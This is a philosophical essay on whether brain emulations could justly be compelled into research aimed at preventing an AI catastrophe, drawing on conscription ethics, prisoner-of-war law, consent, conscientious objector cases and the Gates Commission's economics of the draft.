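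Emma has no single predecessor whose citizenship or debts she could inherit, because the company builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and starts her with settings averaged across them.

### A duty that needs no citizenship

The duty to rescue avoids these problems. An emulation that could save many lives without sacrificing too much ought to do so, even if it began running yesterday and belongs to no country. This duty supports the fourth premise better than the other two grounds for conscription do.

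But the argument applies just as much to biological people. When a river floods a town, everyone who can lift a sandbag has the same reason to help, and a mayor who sent only the lodgers would need to justify that choice. Biological people could help prevent an AI catastrophe by stopping work on dangerous systems, by funding research that harms nobody or, if only emulations could serve as subjects, by offering their own brains for scanning.

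One could reply that people should do what they are best placed to do, like the physician on Nili's train. This is a good reason to ask emulations first when no one else can do the work, but it would not excuse everyone else from doing what they can. Nili himself thinks a country that refuses to do its own share can lose the authority to push others into danger.

A duty to save lives leaves some choice about how to save them. An emulated engineer who could do more good by designing safer AI than by undergoing experiments would have a reason to refuse the experiments, and the laboratory could not fairly accuse the engineer of shirking.

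### What resident foreigners owe

Resident foreigners may be the closest human parallel to emulations that live freely in a country. In "Political Alienation and Military Service," Walzer compared many Americans to resident foreigners and asked what such foreigners owe to a society that protects them. His answer, as Klosko sets it out, relies on a nineteenth-century rule of international law. The jurist William Edward Hall wrote in 1890 that a foreigner is "politically a stranger" to the country he lives in. He must obey its laws and avoid harming its political interests, and the government may make him help with police work and firefighting. It may make him fight only when an invasion threatens serious devastation. Ancient Athens similarly put its resident foreigners in special units that it used only for its own defense.

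Walzer concluded that resident foreigners must help defend society against destruction but need not serve the state's other purposes. He wanted to offer young Americans the same terms at 19 or 20. Each could either become a full citizen and accept the draft, or become a "resident alien at home," who would permanently give up political rights and serve only in an emergency. In *On Obligation and Civil Disobedience*, a 1971 review of Walzer's book, Childress adds that even this limited duty may be owed to society rather than to the state.

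The United States has demanded more than this from foreigners. *A Duty to Defend?* (Bredbenner, 2012) traces federal laws for conscripting them back to the Civil War. The 1940 draft law covered male citizens and "every other male person residing in the United States." In *United States v. Lamothe*, a man who had refused to report for induction in April 1945 argued on appeal that under international law only citizenship could create a duty to serve. Non-citizens remained liable until the draft ended in 1973, and most of those of the relevant age and sex must still register, including people in the country illegally, according to *B. Military Service*.

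A defender of compulsory research would find more support in Walzer's exception for emergencies than in American practice. An AI catastrophe would destroy society, so even an emulation with no political rights might seem to owe its help.

However, Walzer has trouble explaining why a resident foreigner has a duty to fight in an emergency. He thought that political obligations arise from consent, yet under his scheme someone who had expressly declined to become a full citizen would still have to fight an invader. Klosko argues that such a duty must have some other source, most obviously the benefits that a resident receives, such as the rule of law and national defense. This seems right, and it limits the comparison with emulations. A Canadian living in Ohio can call the police, sue his employer and move back to Canada. An emulation that could do the equivalent might have the same emergency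 duty. But an emulation that a laboratory could legally delete has not received the protection that is supposed to give rise to the foreigner's duty.

Service can also come before membership. *Who Fights* (2008) notes that people usually assume duties follow from citizenship, but foreigners in the American armed forces can earn citizenship by serving. A government might make emulations a similar offer. But a foreign recruit already has legal rights, and usually another country to live in. If an emulation could get protection from deletion only by agreeing to be a research subject, the government would be making it earn a protection that other people have from birth.

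### Prisoners of war and people under occupation

A laboratory's emulations may have more in common with people an enemy has captured. The Hague Convention of 1899 forbade an occupying army to force inhabitants to take part in military operations against their own country. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 went further by making it a grave breach to force prisoners of war or people in occupied territory to serve in the hostile power's forces. Prieto Rudolphy cites a United Nations report that Russia has nevertheless conscripted at least 18,000 men from occupied Crimea.

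The ban applies no matter how good the captor's cause is. Ukraine is defending itself against an illegal invasion, but it would commit a war crime if it forced Russian prisoners to help. Trying to save humanity therefore would not be enough to exempt a government from a similar rule for emulations.

Prieto Rudolphy considers several explanations for the ban. The ban may encourage soldiers to surrender, but this would not explain why it also covers civilians under occupation. Respect for people's loyalty to their country does not fully explain it either, since a Russian prisoner's loyalty would be to a state that is committing aggression. She finds the prisoner's vulnerability a more convincing explanation. The philosopher Larry May describes prisoners of war as "utterly dependent on their captors," and a government has an incentive to send such people on the worst missions. She cites a study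 that found highly democratic states face strong pressure to keep their own military casualties down. Their governments face much less pressure over casualties among foreigners, who cannot vote them out of office.

Vulnerability explains why compelling a prisoner is worse than compelling a citizen, but she notes that it can't show whether either is wrong. Hitting a child is worse than hitting an adult, but that doesn't make it all right to hit an adult. She argues that compelling prisoners is wrong because people held by a foreign power generally have no duty to fight for it. She thinks many citizens have no duty to fight for their government either, and adds that governments can also use citizens as cannon fodder, particularly members of oppressed minorities.

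Like the prisoner, an emulation on a laboratory's computers depends on its captors to stay conscious, and voters might be pleased to see it take risks that would otherwise fall on them. If it has received nothing from the community, it does not owe the community service in return. In some ways it would be worse off than a prisoner of war. The Geneva Conventions let the Red Cross visit prisoners of war and require their captors to send them home when the fighting ends. An emulation might have no home to return to and no government inquiring about its welfare.

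A defender could answer that prisoners are enemies and emulations are not, but that difference matters less because the ban also protects civilians under occupation who have never fought anyone. A better reply is that an emulation might have a duty to rescue people even if it owed the state nothing. A Russian prisoner might have the same duty if he could help to stop a massacre. The law still forbids Ukraine to force him, and his vulnerability is a good reason for this, since captors who were allowed to enforce their prisoners' moral duties would soon claim to find many such duties. The same reason would apply to a laboratory holding an emulation, but with much less force if the emulation owned its hardware, lived among other people and could vote.

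### Emulations that exist only to be subjects

Some emulations might exist only because researchers wanted subjects. A defender of compulsion could argue that these emulations owe the most, since they would not exist without the program.

We don't usually think that being created puts anyone in debt in this way. Parents owe their baby food and care, and a man who had a son in order to get a farmhand would have no better claim to the son's labor than any other father. Children may come to owe their parents something for years of kindness, but an emulation that a laboratory made to experiment on would have little such kindness to repay.

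Bradley and Saad argue that creating an emulation may itself be wrong. The company in their story makes Emma because she will be useful, not because it plans to care about her. It can foresee that it will harm her, and that most of the harm will not be for her benefit. The harm could also far exceed what any human life contains, because one stage of testing puts Emma through about ten million years of experience in just under two years. Their argument does not extend to having children in general, since few parents do anything like this. Their other challenges include suffering, deception, brainwashing, confinement and destruction, and research on an unwilling emulated subject could easily involve all five.

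The company might reply that Emma's life is good on the whole and that the realistic alternative was not to create her at all. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Helping a colleague get a large pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose, even if the rise does her more good than the punch does harm. They add that a pleasant life for later versions of Emma would not make up for what the company did to earlier ones, just as a thief does not repay his victim by giving money to a stranger.

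The example is not quite parallel, because the colleague could have had the rise without the punch, whereas the company would say that Emma could not have had her life without the treatment. But once an emulation is running, its makers can choose not to harm it. They would not have started it without planning the harm, but that is a fact about their motives and gives the emulation no reason to submit.

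Chomanski is more open to creating emulations, but he is concerned about their vulnerability. Following the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, he considers someone extremely vulnerable to you if they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from you, and depend on your discretion to provide it. An emulation cannot choose whether to be created in this condition, unlike airline passengers, who depend on a pilot for their lives but choose to board.

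To decide when imposing such vulnerability is acceptable, Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects for a man named Balthasar. The child would have an indestructible device in its body that lets Balthasar alter its personality or kill it at any time. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world reliably acts justly, but must refuse if people there enjoy cruelty. In the real world, the answer depends on whether institutions would keep Balthasar from abusing his power. Chomanski is skeptical that licensing or ethics boards would do this reliably, so he suggests letting emulations earn money and hire competing firms to protect them.

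A program of compulsory research would do badly on this test. Balthasar would be accepting the child because he intended to use the device. If he said that he would use it only to prevent a catastrophe, and that this would not be abuse, he would have to show that the child owed such a sacrifice. Having put the child in his power would not help him show this.

The makers also could not create an obligation by extracting a promise. Klosko imagines a hospital that infects a man with a deadly virus and then offers him the only cure in return for half his income for life. If he agrees, his promise does not bind him, because the hospital caused his predicament to extract that promise. A laboratory that created an emulation dependent on its servers, and kept them running only if the emulation promised to serve, would be in the same position as the hospital.

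Even if makers could create an emulation that wanted to serve, that wish would not oblige it to serve. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whose deepest wish is to dive into the sun and send back data. If Sun Probe changed its mind halfway and turned around, it would break no promise. Bradley and Saad doubt that creating Sun Probe would be clearly acceptable, partly because its makers may have denied it a fair chance to reconsider its values. They also doubt that developers could give an emulation the right values from the start, since Emma acquires hers through a long training process that already wrongs her.

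Developers might also argue that harming an emulation is the lesser evil, even if it owes them nothing. Bradley and Saad do not rule this out in principle, but they think people should be very skeptical of it, given how often groups have harmed outsiders for their own benefit. They also point out that developers can bring about the emergency they cite. If each company mistreats its emulations because it expects less scrupulous rivals to get ahead, they all help create the race they fear losing.

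## Whether the scanned person's consent binds the emulation, and whether it could refuse

A promise might bind even an emulation that owes the community nothing. Before being scanned, someone could sign an agreement to take part in dangerous research as an emulation, and a laboratory could later try to hold the emulation to it. What the laboratory could justifiably require depends on whether the scanned person agreed, refused or was never asked, and, if the person agreed, on whether the emulation is still willing or objects. Few writers have discussed such agreements, so most of the relevant arguments come from work on biological people.

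### The person agreed and the emulation still agrees

Nobody needs to compel a willing emulation. The emulation's agreement matters most, because it will undergo the experiments. The scanned person's agreement covers what happens before anyone can ask the emulation. Live Science compares a scan that destroys the brain to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Only the person being scanned can accept that risk.

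Somebody must also decide to run the emulation for the first time, when a flawed scan might cause it to wake in distress. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* accepts that a software mind cannot consent to its own creation. It proposes that a guardian, or a data donor who understood the risks, could consent instead. If tests then showed a serious problem, researchers would promptly put the new mind to sleep.

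Relying on the scanned person's consent seems reasonable for the first few minutes after the emulation starts running. Surgeons similarly rely on a form the patient signed before the anesthetic, but they ask again before another operation. Once an emulation can understand and answer a question, the laboratory should ask for its consent. It should also ask every copy, since one copy's willingness to suffer does not make another willing.

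### The person agreed and the emulation objects

Suppose a neuroscientist named Ruth signs a consent form for a year of experiments on her emulation. She dies, the laboratory scans her brain, and the emulation wakes up remembering that she signed it. After a week it wants to stop.

The laboratory could argue that the emulation is Ruth. It has her memories, character and plans, and it would probably expect to keep her savings. A six-month coma would not have released Ruth from her promises. According to Carboncopies, whole brain emulation assumes that psychological continuity can survive the process.

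Philosophers who write about uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, often support this view by imagining a slower procedure. Tiny machines learn to do what Ruth's neurons do, then replace them one at a time. She could talk with her doctors throughout, and no single replacement seems to kill her. If she survives when this takes a year, it is hard to see why she would die if it took an hour.

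The emulation could reply by imagining that the scan had left Ruth's brain intact. She goes home, and the emulation starts running in the laboratory. They are now two people, since one can be in pain while the other is asleep. This emulation is exactly like the one the laboratory would have made by destroying her brain. If it is a new person while Ruth is alive, her death can hardly turn it into Ruth. A new person has promised nothing, even if it seems to remember promising. Locke held that a father's agreement cannot bind his son, and Ruth has no better claim to bind her emulation.

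A case the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984 helps explain why both arguments seem convincing. Surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up with his memories and character. People have survived with half a brain, so if only one transplant had worked, we would say that Parfit had survived. When both work, he cannot be identical to both people, because they are not identical to each other, and neither has a better claim to be him. But it would be odd to call this as bad as death, since the only difference is that the second transplant also worked.

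Parfit concluded that psychological continuity, not identity, is what matters in survival. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping links of memory, intention and character that connect a person to his past. One person can have such links to several later people.

Whether the emulation must keep Ruth's promise can't depend on whether it is identical to her. If it did, the emulation might be bound while it was the only copy but released once another laboratory started a second one, and what happens in another building does not release anyone from a promise. The laboratory would do better to appeal to psychological continuity with Ruth, which every new copy has. Parfit allowed that a commitment might weaken as a person's links to his earlier self weakened. A newly started emulation would have strong links to Ruth, so her promise might have considerable force at first. But experiments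 that altered its memory or character would weaken both those links and the laboratory's claim.

Ruth might try to prevent this by telling the laboratory to ignore any later objection. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and wants to give them to the peasants. He signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her when he is older. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from her promise, and that he no longer existed.

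Even if the story shows that a person can bind his later self, the older man stands to lose land that he has never needed, whereas Ruth's emulation would have to endure the experiments. If the emulation is too different from Ruth to release the laboratory from its promise to her, it is also different enough to say that it never agreed to suffer.

The laboratory has a further problem even if the emulation is Ruth, because living people who agree to take part in research may change their minds.

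### Enlistment and the right to withdraw

A recruit who volunteers for four years in the army usually can't resign in the second because he dislikes the life, and if he leaves anyway he commits a crime. Research subjects, by contrast, can withdraw their consent. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors, allows a subject to end an experiment when continuing seems impossible to him. Later codes let subjects withdraw at any time without penalty.

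Enlistment is unusual among contracts because the person who signs can be forced to serve. If an opera singer breaks a contract to perform, a court may make her pay damages or forbid her to sing for a rival, but it will not normally order her to sing. Under that rule, an emulation that broke Ruth's promise might owe the laboratory money, but the laboratory could not force it to continue.

The army has good reason to be stricter. A sentry who walks away may get his platoon killed, and the others took up their positions on the understanding that he would stay. Research subjects have the right to withdraw because they can't know beforehand what an experiment will be like. This is especially true of emulation, since Ruth had never been an emulation when she signed. Her emulation starts with all her convictions, including those that led her to volunteer, so if it objects after a week, it has probably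 learned something she did not know.

A defender of enlistment could reply that a withdrawal might ruin years of work and waste what other subjects had endured. If the research might prevent an AI catastrophe, far more people could depend on the subject than on any sentry. But a study usually loses only some data when one subject withdraws, and researchers plan for this by recruiting more subjects than they need. The defender would have to show that this subject was irreplaceable and that the experiment was likely to work. The argument would then depend on the emergency, and Ruth's signature would add little to it.

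The right to withdraw is therefore the better default, with room for a narrow exception when leaving would directly endanger others. In studies that deliberately infect volunteers, someone who withdraws may have to stay in quarantine until he is no longer contagious, but the researchers must stop experimenting on him. Similarly, a laboratory might isolate an emulation whose altered mind had become dangerous, but could not continue altering it.

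### Nobody asked, or the person refused

Some people might never have had the chance to agree. A man who left his brain to Alzheimer's research in 2010 probably did not imagine that anyone would run a copy of his mind. The laboratory could presume his consent, as some countries do for organ donation after death. But unlike a dead donor, the emulation would experience whatever the laboratory did to it.

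A guardian could not consent on the emulation's behalf either. Guardians are supposed to protect the people in their care, and a parent may not enroll a child in research likely to cause serious injury merely because others would benefit. And an emulation with the abilities of a normal adult would not need a guardian once it was running.

Such cases are the closest to conscription, because governments don't ask conscripts for their consent. Without a promise to rely on, the state could still argue from fair play or the duty to rescue.

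If the person refused, scanning him would wrong him before any experiment began. His refusal is also good evidence that the emulation would refuse, because it would start with his convictions. A laboratory that ran the emulation anyway would be creating someone it expected to refuse.

The emulation might still volunteer. If it is a new person, the scanned person's refusal does not bind it, just as his promise would not have. If it is the same person, he may change his mind. Its agreement could therefore be valid, but the laboratory should have to explain how it obtained that agreement. If a man refused on principle and his emulation agrees while running on the laboratory's computer, observers can reasonably suspect pressure or editing. An outside examiner could compare the running emulation with the original scan.

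### Enforcement that leaves a choice

A state may sometimes enforce a duty against a person's will, but Nili argues that it must still leave conscripts a real choice. He contrasts two ways of enforcing a duty. Outcome enforcement secures the result whatever the person does. For example, if a court has ordered a man to compensate people harmed by his lies, officials can take the money from his bank account. But a parent who wants a son to apologize sincerely to a friend cannot get that result by making him say the words. The parent can instead use incentive-based enforcement, such as taking away activities the boy enjoys in the hope that he thinks about what he did.

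Nili thinks that only incentive-based enforcement of conscription can be defensible. In his view, a draft is meant to protect liberty, so a government contradicts that purpose if it leaves people no freedom to refuse. It may threaten a man with prison for the length of the war if he doesn't enlist, but not with a firing squad, life in prison or permanent separation from his children.

The firing squad does not quite fit Nili's distinction. If a man would rather be shot than serve, the government can shoot him, but it can't get his service that way. The threat is wrong because it is so severe. Nili's view therefore seems to require both that the penalty be one a person could reasonably choose to accept and that the government not get its result by bypassing the person's decision.

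Armies have had little opportunity to break the second limit, because they can drag a man to the front but need his cooperation to make him fight. Medical researchers need less cooperation, since they can infect a man who is strapped to a bed. Researchers working on an emulation might need none, even for tasks that require thought.

Chomanski quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the operator of a simulated world to a god, able to adjust the minds of the people in it, control their surroundings, or return the world to a saved point. A laboratory could use saved points to obtain agreement without editing anything. Suppose an emulation has a 5 percent chance of agreeing each time researchers ask. If they restart it from the same backup after every refusal, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one agreement in 60 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about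 95 percent. The emulation that finally agreed would know nothing about the earlier refusals. Its agreement would not show that it had a choice, because the laboratory would have asked again after any refusal.

Nili allows outcome enforcement when only the result matters, and a defender of compulsion might argue that an unwilling subject's data are as useful as money taken from an unwilling debtor. But the debtor can still decide how to live, and even whether to appeal, while an experiment that alters a mind may damage the subject's ability to decide anything. Nili's reason for protecting choice would also apply, because a government that claims to defend liberty contradicts itself by abolishing a subject's liberty, whether or not it needs the subject's help.

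Editing an emulation until it agreed would not produce valid consent. If the edit left it the same person, the laboratory would have overridden that person's refusal. If the edit produced someone else, the person who refused would still not have agreed, and might no longer exist.

Armies also change people's minds, and basic training can turn a reluctant civilian into someone who would die for his unit. But some recruits notice what their instructors are doing and resist it. An edit could remove an emulation's wish to resist along with its objection. An edit made at the emulation's request would be different, because the emulation would have decided before its mind was changed. A frightened volunteer, for example, might ask to feel less anxious, much as a nervous speaker might take a pill.

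### How the law protects conscientious objectors

European human rights law was slow to recognize a right to refuse military service. The European Convention on Human Rights excludes from its definition of forced labor both military service and the alternative service that conscientious objectors do "in countries where they are recognised." For decades the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints, took these words to mean that each country could decide whether to recognize objectors.

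In *Bayatyan v. Armenia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights abandoned that interpretation by sixteen votes to one. Bayatyan, a Jehovah's Witness, had refused military service and asked to do civilian work. Armenia had no civilian alternative at the time, so a court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, of which he served about ten and a half months. The judges held that freedom of conscience protects a person whose objection comes from "a serious and insurmountable conflict" between military service and his conscience or genuine beliefs, religious or otherwise.

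The judges in Bayatyan v. Armenia reasoned that nearly every European country with a draft had found a way to accommodate objectors, so Armenia needed a compelling reason to punish one. They also answered the complaint that objectors are free riders, noting that Bayatyan had offered to share the burden by doing other work and Armenia had given him no way to do so.

The Armenian judge, Alvina Gyulumyan, dissented, arguing that the court should protect the rights already in the Convention and not create new ones. The Convention's wording partly supports her, because it mentions objectors only in countries that recognize them. The majority replied that the clause merely explains what counts as forced labor. The majority's moral argument is strong whichever reading is correct. If a state can get useful work from someone without violating his conscience, it has little reason to imprison him.

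Ukraine shows that such a right can disappear in an emergency. According to ZMINA's *Believers behind bars* (2026), members of ten religious organizations could do alternative service before the full-scale invasion, but the law did not cover wartime mobilization. Just Security explains that the Supreme Court interpreted the law as applying only to the regular draft of men aged 18 to 25. ZMINA's *European conscientious objection group calls for release of imprisoned believers in Ukraine* reports that the authorities approved no applications for alternative service in more than four years of full-scale war.

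In October 2025 Ukraine's Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had refused to serve. HRWF's *The UN scrutinizes religious freedom in occupied and sovereign Ukraine* reports the court's view that European case law did not apply unconditionally during a war on this scale. But the UN human rights office says the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights permits no exception to the right of conscientious objection. The court does let believers serve without weapons, but this is little help to Jehovah's Witnesses, who also refuse to wear a uniform, swear an oath or take military orders.

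By July 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors had opened more than a thousand cases against objectors. In *Longest prison sentence yet for conscientious objector*, Forum 18 questions why so many face charges meant only for soldiers. In a later report, it counts 30 objectors serving prison sentences and seven more awaiting appeals. In November a court in the Lviv region sentenced a Jehovah's Witness minister to three years in prison, although he had applied for alternative service as soon as he refused his summons. Мирний (2026), in *Jehovah’s Witness jailed for three years in Lviv Region*, adds that Ukraine has promised the European Union a law on alternative service during martial law. The government had planned to have it in place by mid-2026, but parliament had not adopted it by the end of September.

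A prison sentence keeps the objector out of the army, so it may fit Nili's rule. But Vovk's *How should government deal with conscientious objectors in wartime?* reports that the authorities have forced some objectors into the army and illegally held others on military bases, often for months. ZMINA's *Council of Europe calls on Ukraine to allow alternative service for believers* (2026) reports 44 cases against Jehovah's Witnesses for absence without leave, which carries up to ten years in prison. Enlisting a man against his will comes close to outcome enforcement, though he can still refuse to pick up a rifle.

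Ukraine needs soldiers, and some men might pretend to be religious to avoid the front. But the government could test their sincerity, and many believers could do useful civilian work. Experts cited by ZMINA think the lack of a wartime alternative to military service may affect at least 20,000 believers.

Even if courts applied the right of conscientious objection to emulations, it would protect only those who believed that service was wrong, not those who were simply afraid. An emulation that wanted to stop because an experiment was agonizing would need a research subject's right to withdraw, which requires no reason.

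### What a right to refuse would require for an emulation

A human objector who goes to prison keeps control of his body, other people usually know where he is, and he can go home when his sentence ends. An emulation might have none of these advantages, so giving it the same legal right to refuse would not be enough to make refusal possible.

To be able to refuse, an emulation would first need a stop mechanism that the researchers could not disable. Using it to end the experiment should not delete the emulation, since a subject that could leave only by dying would have little choice. The laboratory should not simply pause the emulation either, because a paused emulation cannot complain. A pause could give an outside body time to move the emulation elsewhere, but there would have to be a deadline for running it again.

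The outside body would also need a record of every copy, edit and restart, kept where the laboratory could not alter it. Otherwise the body would see one agreement without learning of the 59 refusals before it. Once an emulation had refused, the laboratory should not be allowed to restore an earlier backup and ask again. Since an edit could remove the wish to leave, inspectors would have to check for unauthorized changes as well as interview the subject. If a subject could not express its wishes, researchers should not treat its silence as agreement.

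The emulation would then need somewhere to run. Chomanski suggests that a person is less vulnerable when more independent providers can supply what he needs. An emulation that could run only on the laboratory's computers would have to stay on good terms with the people it was refusing. It would be safer if it could choose among several hosts and had money to pay them. The laboratory could put that money in a trust before first running the emulation, and include enough to pay for its care if the research damaged it.

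A government might accept these protections but still penalize refusal, as governments do with conscripts who refuse to serve. It would have to measure any prison sentence by the time the emulation experienced. Three years in prison at a thousand times human speed would feel like three thousand years, which is far harsher than the life sentence Nili rules out. A three-year pause would feel like no time, although the emulation's friends would be three years older when it resumed. A fine might be fairer, if the emulation could still afford to keep running after paying it.

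These requirements would make compulsory research slower and more expensive, and some subjects would choose the penalty. A military draft that leaves people a real choice has the same effects. If a laboratory could not let an emulation refuse and go on living, the government could not conscript that emulation in the only way Nili thinks defensible.

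## Whether the risks and the need for compulsion are comparable

Even if an emulation owed the community something and had a real way to refuse, a government that cited the draft as precedent would still have to show that it was asking for a comparable sacrifice and that volunteers could not do the work.

### How dangerous the Vietnam draft was

The National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* counts 17,671 draftees among the 58,220 Americans who died in that war. According to the Selective Service System's *Induction Statistics*, the government drafted 1,857,304 men between August 1964 and February 1973. Dividing the deaths by the inductions gives a death rate of 0.95 percent, or about one draftee in 105.

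This figure is approximate, since the Archives warns that its counts are not official statistics and its records don't show whether 182 of the dead were draftees. If all 182 were, the rate would rise only to 0.96 percent. The count includes deaths from accidents and illness as well as combat, but not men who came home badly wounded. It also leaves out men who enlisted because they expected a draft notice, since the records list them as regulars or reservists.

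Draftees' risk also varied widely around the average, and most of them never went to Vietnam. The website We Are the Mighty puts the number sent there at 648,500. If that unofficial figure is right, about 2.7 percent of them died. The war killed 16,899 Americans in 1968 and 759 in 1972, so a man drafted in 1967 was probably in far more danger than one drafted in 1971.

Even a draftee sent to Vietnam was very likely to survive, but an emulated subject would have no chance of surviving an experiment that always ended with its deletion.

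### Prospects before the draw and harm after it

A policy that looks fair before anyone knows who will suffer from it can look terrible to the person who does. The contract theorist's defense of the draft is an ex ante justification, meaning that it depends on each person's prospects beforehand. An ex post justification depends on what happens to the people the policy harms.

Philosophers have debated the difference mainly in connection with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an action is right if it follows principles nobody could reasonably reject. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) explains that, under contractualism, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally. A million headaches therefore cannot add up to outweigh one death. But it is unclear whether someone who might die should object to the death itself or only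 to the risk of it.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) discusses an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death, so about a thousand will die. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for every child, compared with 8 for the safe one. An ex ante contractualist therefore chooses the risky vaccine. An ex post contractualist chooses the safe one, because a dead child has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralyzed leg.

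Frick's preference for the risky vaccine seems right. A parent deciding for one child would choose it, and the parents of the other 999,999 have the same reason to.

But the ex ante view might permit a rule that picks a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether or not they agree. Suikkanen explains that everyone might favor this rule beforehand, since each person would probably gain from the medical progress and would be very unlikely to be picked. Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for this reason but later accepted it.

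Frick answers with his Decomposition Test. As Steuwer (2021) describes it in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, the test requires each action in a policy to be justifiable to everyone at the time someone performs it. Drawing a name might pass, but experimenting on the person whose name was drawn does not, because by then he faces severe harm rather than just a small chance of it.

A wartime draft can pass this test more easily. If a draftee has a 1 percent chance of dying in the army, and civilians would face a greater risk without an army, his commander can justify sending him even after his name is drawn. An order that means certain death is much harder to justify.

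Steuwer illustrates this with a story that Anatol Rapoport published but could not vouch for. At an Allied air base in the Second World War, only one bomber pilot in four survived his missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the others would not have flown. This would have raised each pilot's chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, but the base rejected it. Steuwer thinks the base was right because the plan would have doomed the pilots it sent out, whereas pilots shot down on ordinary missions were unlucky.

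Still, the plan would have killed 50 of every 100 pilots instead of 75. If all the pilots had agreed to the draw, it is hard to see what would have been wrong with it. Without their agreement, a commander would have had to order a particular man to his death, and the fact that he could have drawn a different lot is a poor reason for him to go. Compulsory experiments that end in deletion are like imposing the rejected plan on pilots who never agreed to it.

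Rüger also objects to relying on prospects, since they can change merely because people know less. In his example, a villain will either kill the one hostage standing in a weak glass box or slightly disfigure 25 others in stronger boxes. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her life. If the boxes are opaque, each of the 26 hostages has slightly better prospects if you let the villain kill whoever is in the weak one. Rüger finds it absurd that covering the glass could make this permissible. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could not excuse a fatal experiment by choosing not to find out which emulation it would kill.

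### A million conscripts and a thousand copies

In an example with invented numbers, a draft exposes each of 1,000,000 people to a 1 percent risk of death. A research project instead picks one of 1,000,000 people by lot, scans him, runs 1,000 copies and deletes each copy after a harmful test. For simplicity, the example counts each deletion as a death and assumes that the scan leaves him unharmed, although no present method could scan a whole brain without harm.

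| | Draft | Research project |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Each person's prospects before the draw | 1 percent chance of dying | 0.0001 percent chance of being scanned |
| Prospects afterward | 1 percent chance of death for each conscript | Certain death for each copy |

The project causes a tenth as many deaths as the draft. A person's chance of being scanned is one ten-thousandth of a conscript's chance of dying. But once a copy is running, its risk of death is 100 times a conscript's.

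The tiny chance of being scanned makes the project look safer than it is, because the person drawn goes home after the scan and the copies die. If each copy is a new person, it was never in the draw and was certain to die from the moment it started running, so the laboratory could not attribute its death to bad luck.

The laboratory might reply that each copy is a continuation of the man and took the same one-in-a-million chance as everyone else. But then losing the draw means being deleted a thousand times, an average of 0.001 deletions per person in the draw, compared with 0.01 deaths per person in the draft. The project's advantage before the draw shrinks from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of 10, and would disappear if the laboratory ran 10,000 copies.

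The result changes if deleting a copy is not death when a backup survives. Suppose every copy starts from the same saved file, the test takes eight hours, and the file is kept afterward. If each copy loses only those eight hours, the project kills nobody. The copies together lose 8,000 hours, less than a year of experience, while the draft still kills 10,000 people.

The backup makes this difference only if somebody eventually runs it, since a file that is never run gives nobody a future. It must also be recent. A copy deleted ten years after its backup would lose ten years of memories and friendships. A copy about to be deleted might also reasonably doubt that it would be the one to wake up from the file.

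Restoring someone from a backup afterwards would not undo the copies' suffering. We would not excuse a surgeon who operated on a conscious patient and then gave him a drug to erase the memory. If the test hurts throughout, the copies would suffer for a total of 8,000 hours. If they ran at a thousand times human speed for eight hours of laboratory time, each would experience about eleven months of pain.

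Compensation raises a similar problem. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why society should compensate the victims of useful but risky activities. Governments pay pensions to wounded soldiers and the families of dead ones. A laboratory could pay the emulation restored from the backup, but unless that emulation is the same person as the deleted copy, the money would go to somebody who had not been hurt.

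### The hidden tax on conscripts

Even if the risks were comparable, a government should not compel people to do what others would do willingly. Economists made this case against the American draft. The President's Commission on an All-Volunteer Armed Force (1970), usually called the Gates Commission, recommended ending the draft. The Nixon Foundation (2015) describes the economist Milton Friedman as the commission's leading voice.

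The commission argued that conscription is a tax. If a government forces workers to build a highway for less than it would otherwise have to pay them, the workers bear part of the cost instead of taxpayers. A draft similarly shifts part of the cost of defense from taxpayers to soldiers. The commission cited Benjamin Franklin's complaint that the navy, by his estimate, took 50 shillings a month from each sailor it forced to serve, which was the difference between its wages and those on merchant ships.

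The commission measured the tax as the gap between what the army gave a man and what it would have had to offer to persuade him to enlist. For draftees and men who enlisted under threat of the draft just before the Vietnam War, it put the total at $2 billion. They could have earned $1.5 billion more in civilian jobs, and the army would have had to add another $500 million to overcome their reluctance to serve. The tax equaled 48 percent of what they would have earned as civilians. Including income tax, the figure was 51 percent, while comparable civilians paid perhaps 15 percent.

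The commission estimated that if the draft continued, this tax would fall on about 8 percent of the men who turned 19 each year. Others would try to avoid it by staying in college, taking jobs that carried deferments or leaving the country. These efforts seemed to cost about $3 billion, so the public was giving up $2.50 for every dollar the hidden tax collected.

Draftees cost the armed forces so little that commanders also used too many of them. The commission thought civilians could replace 117,000 servicemen in a force of 2.5 million and save perhaps $100 million a year. It pointed out that a draft may take a man who would enlist only for $8,000 a year and leave at home an equally good man who would enlist for $6,000.

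To attract enough volunteers, the commission proposed raising basic pay in the first two years of service from $180 to $315 a month. This would increase the defense budget, but the commission argued that it would lower the real cost of the armed forces, because the budget had never included what draftees lost. RAND's *The Evolution of the All-Volunteer Force* lists the affordability of volunteers, opposition to the war, and the army's loss of confidence in conscription among the reasons the draft ended.

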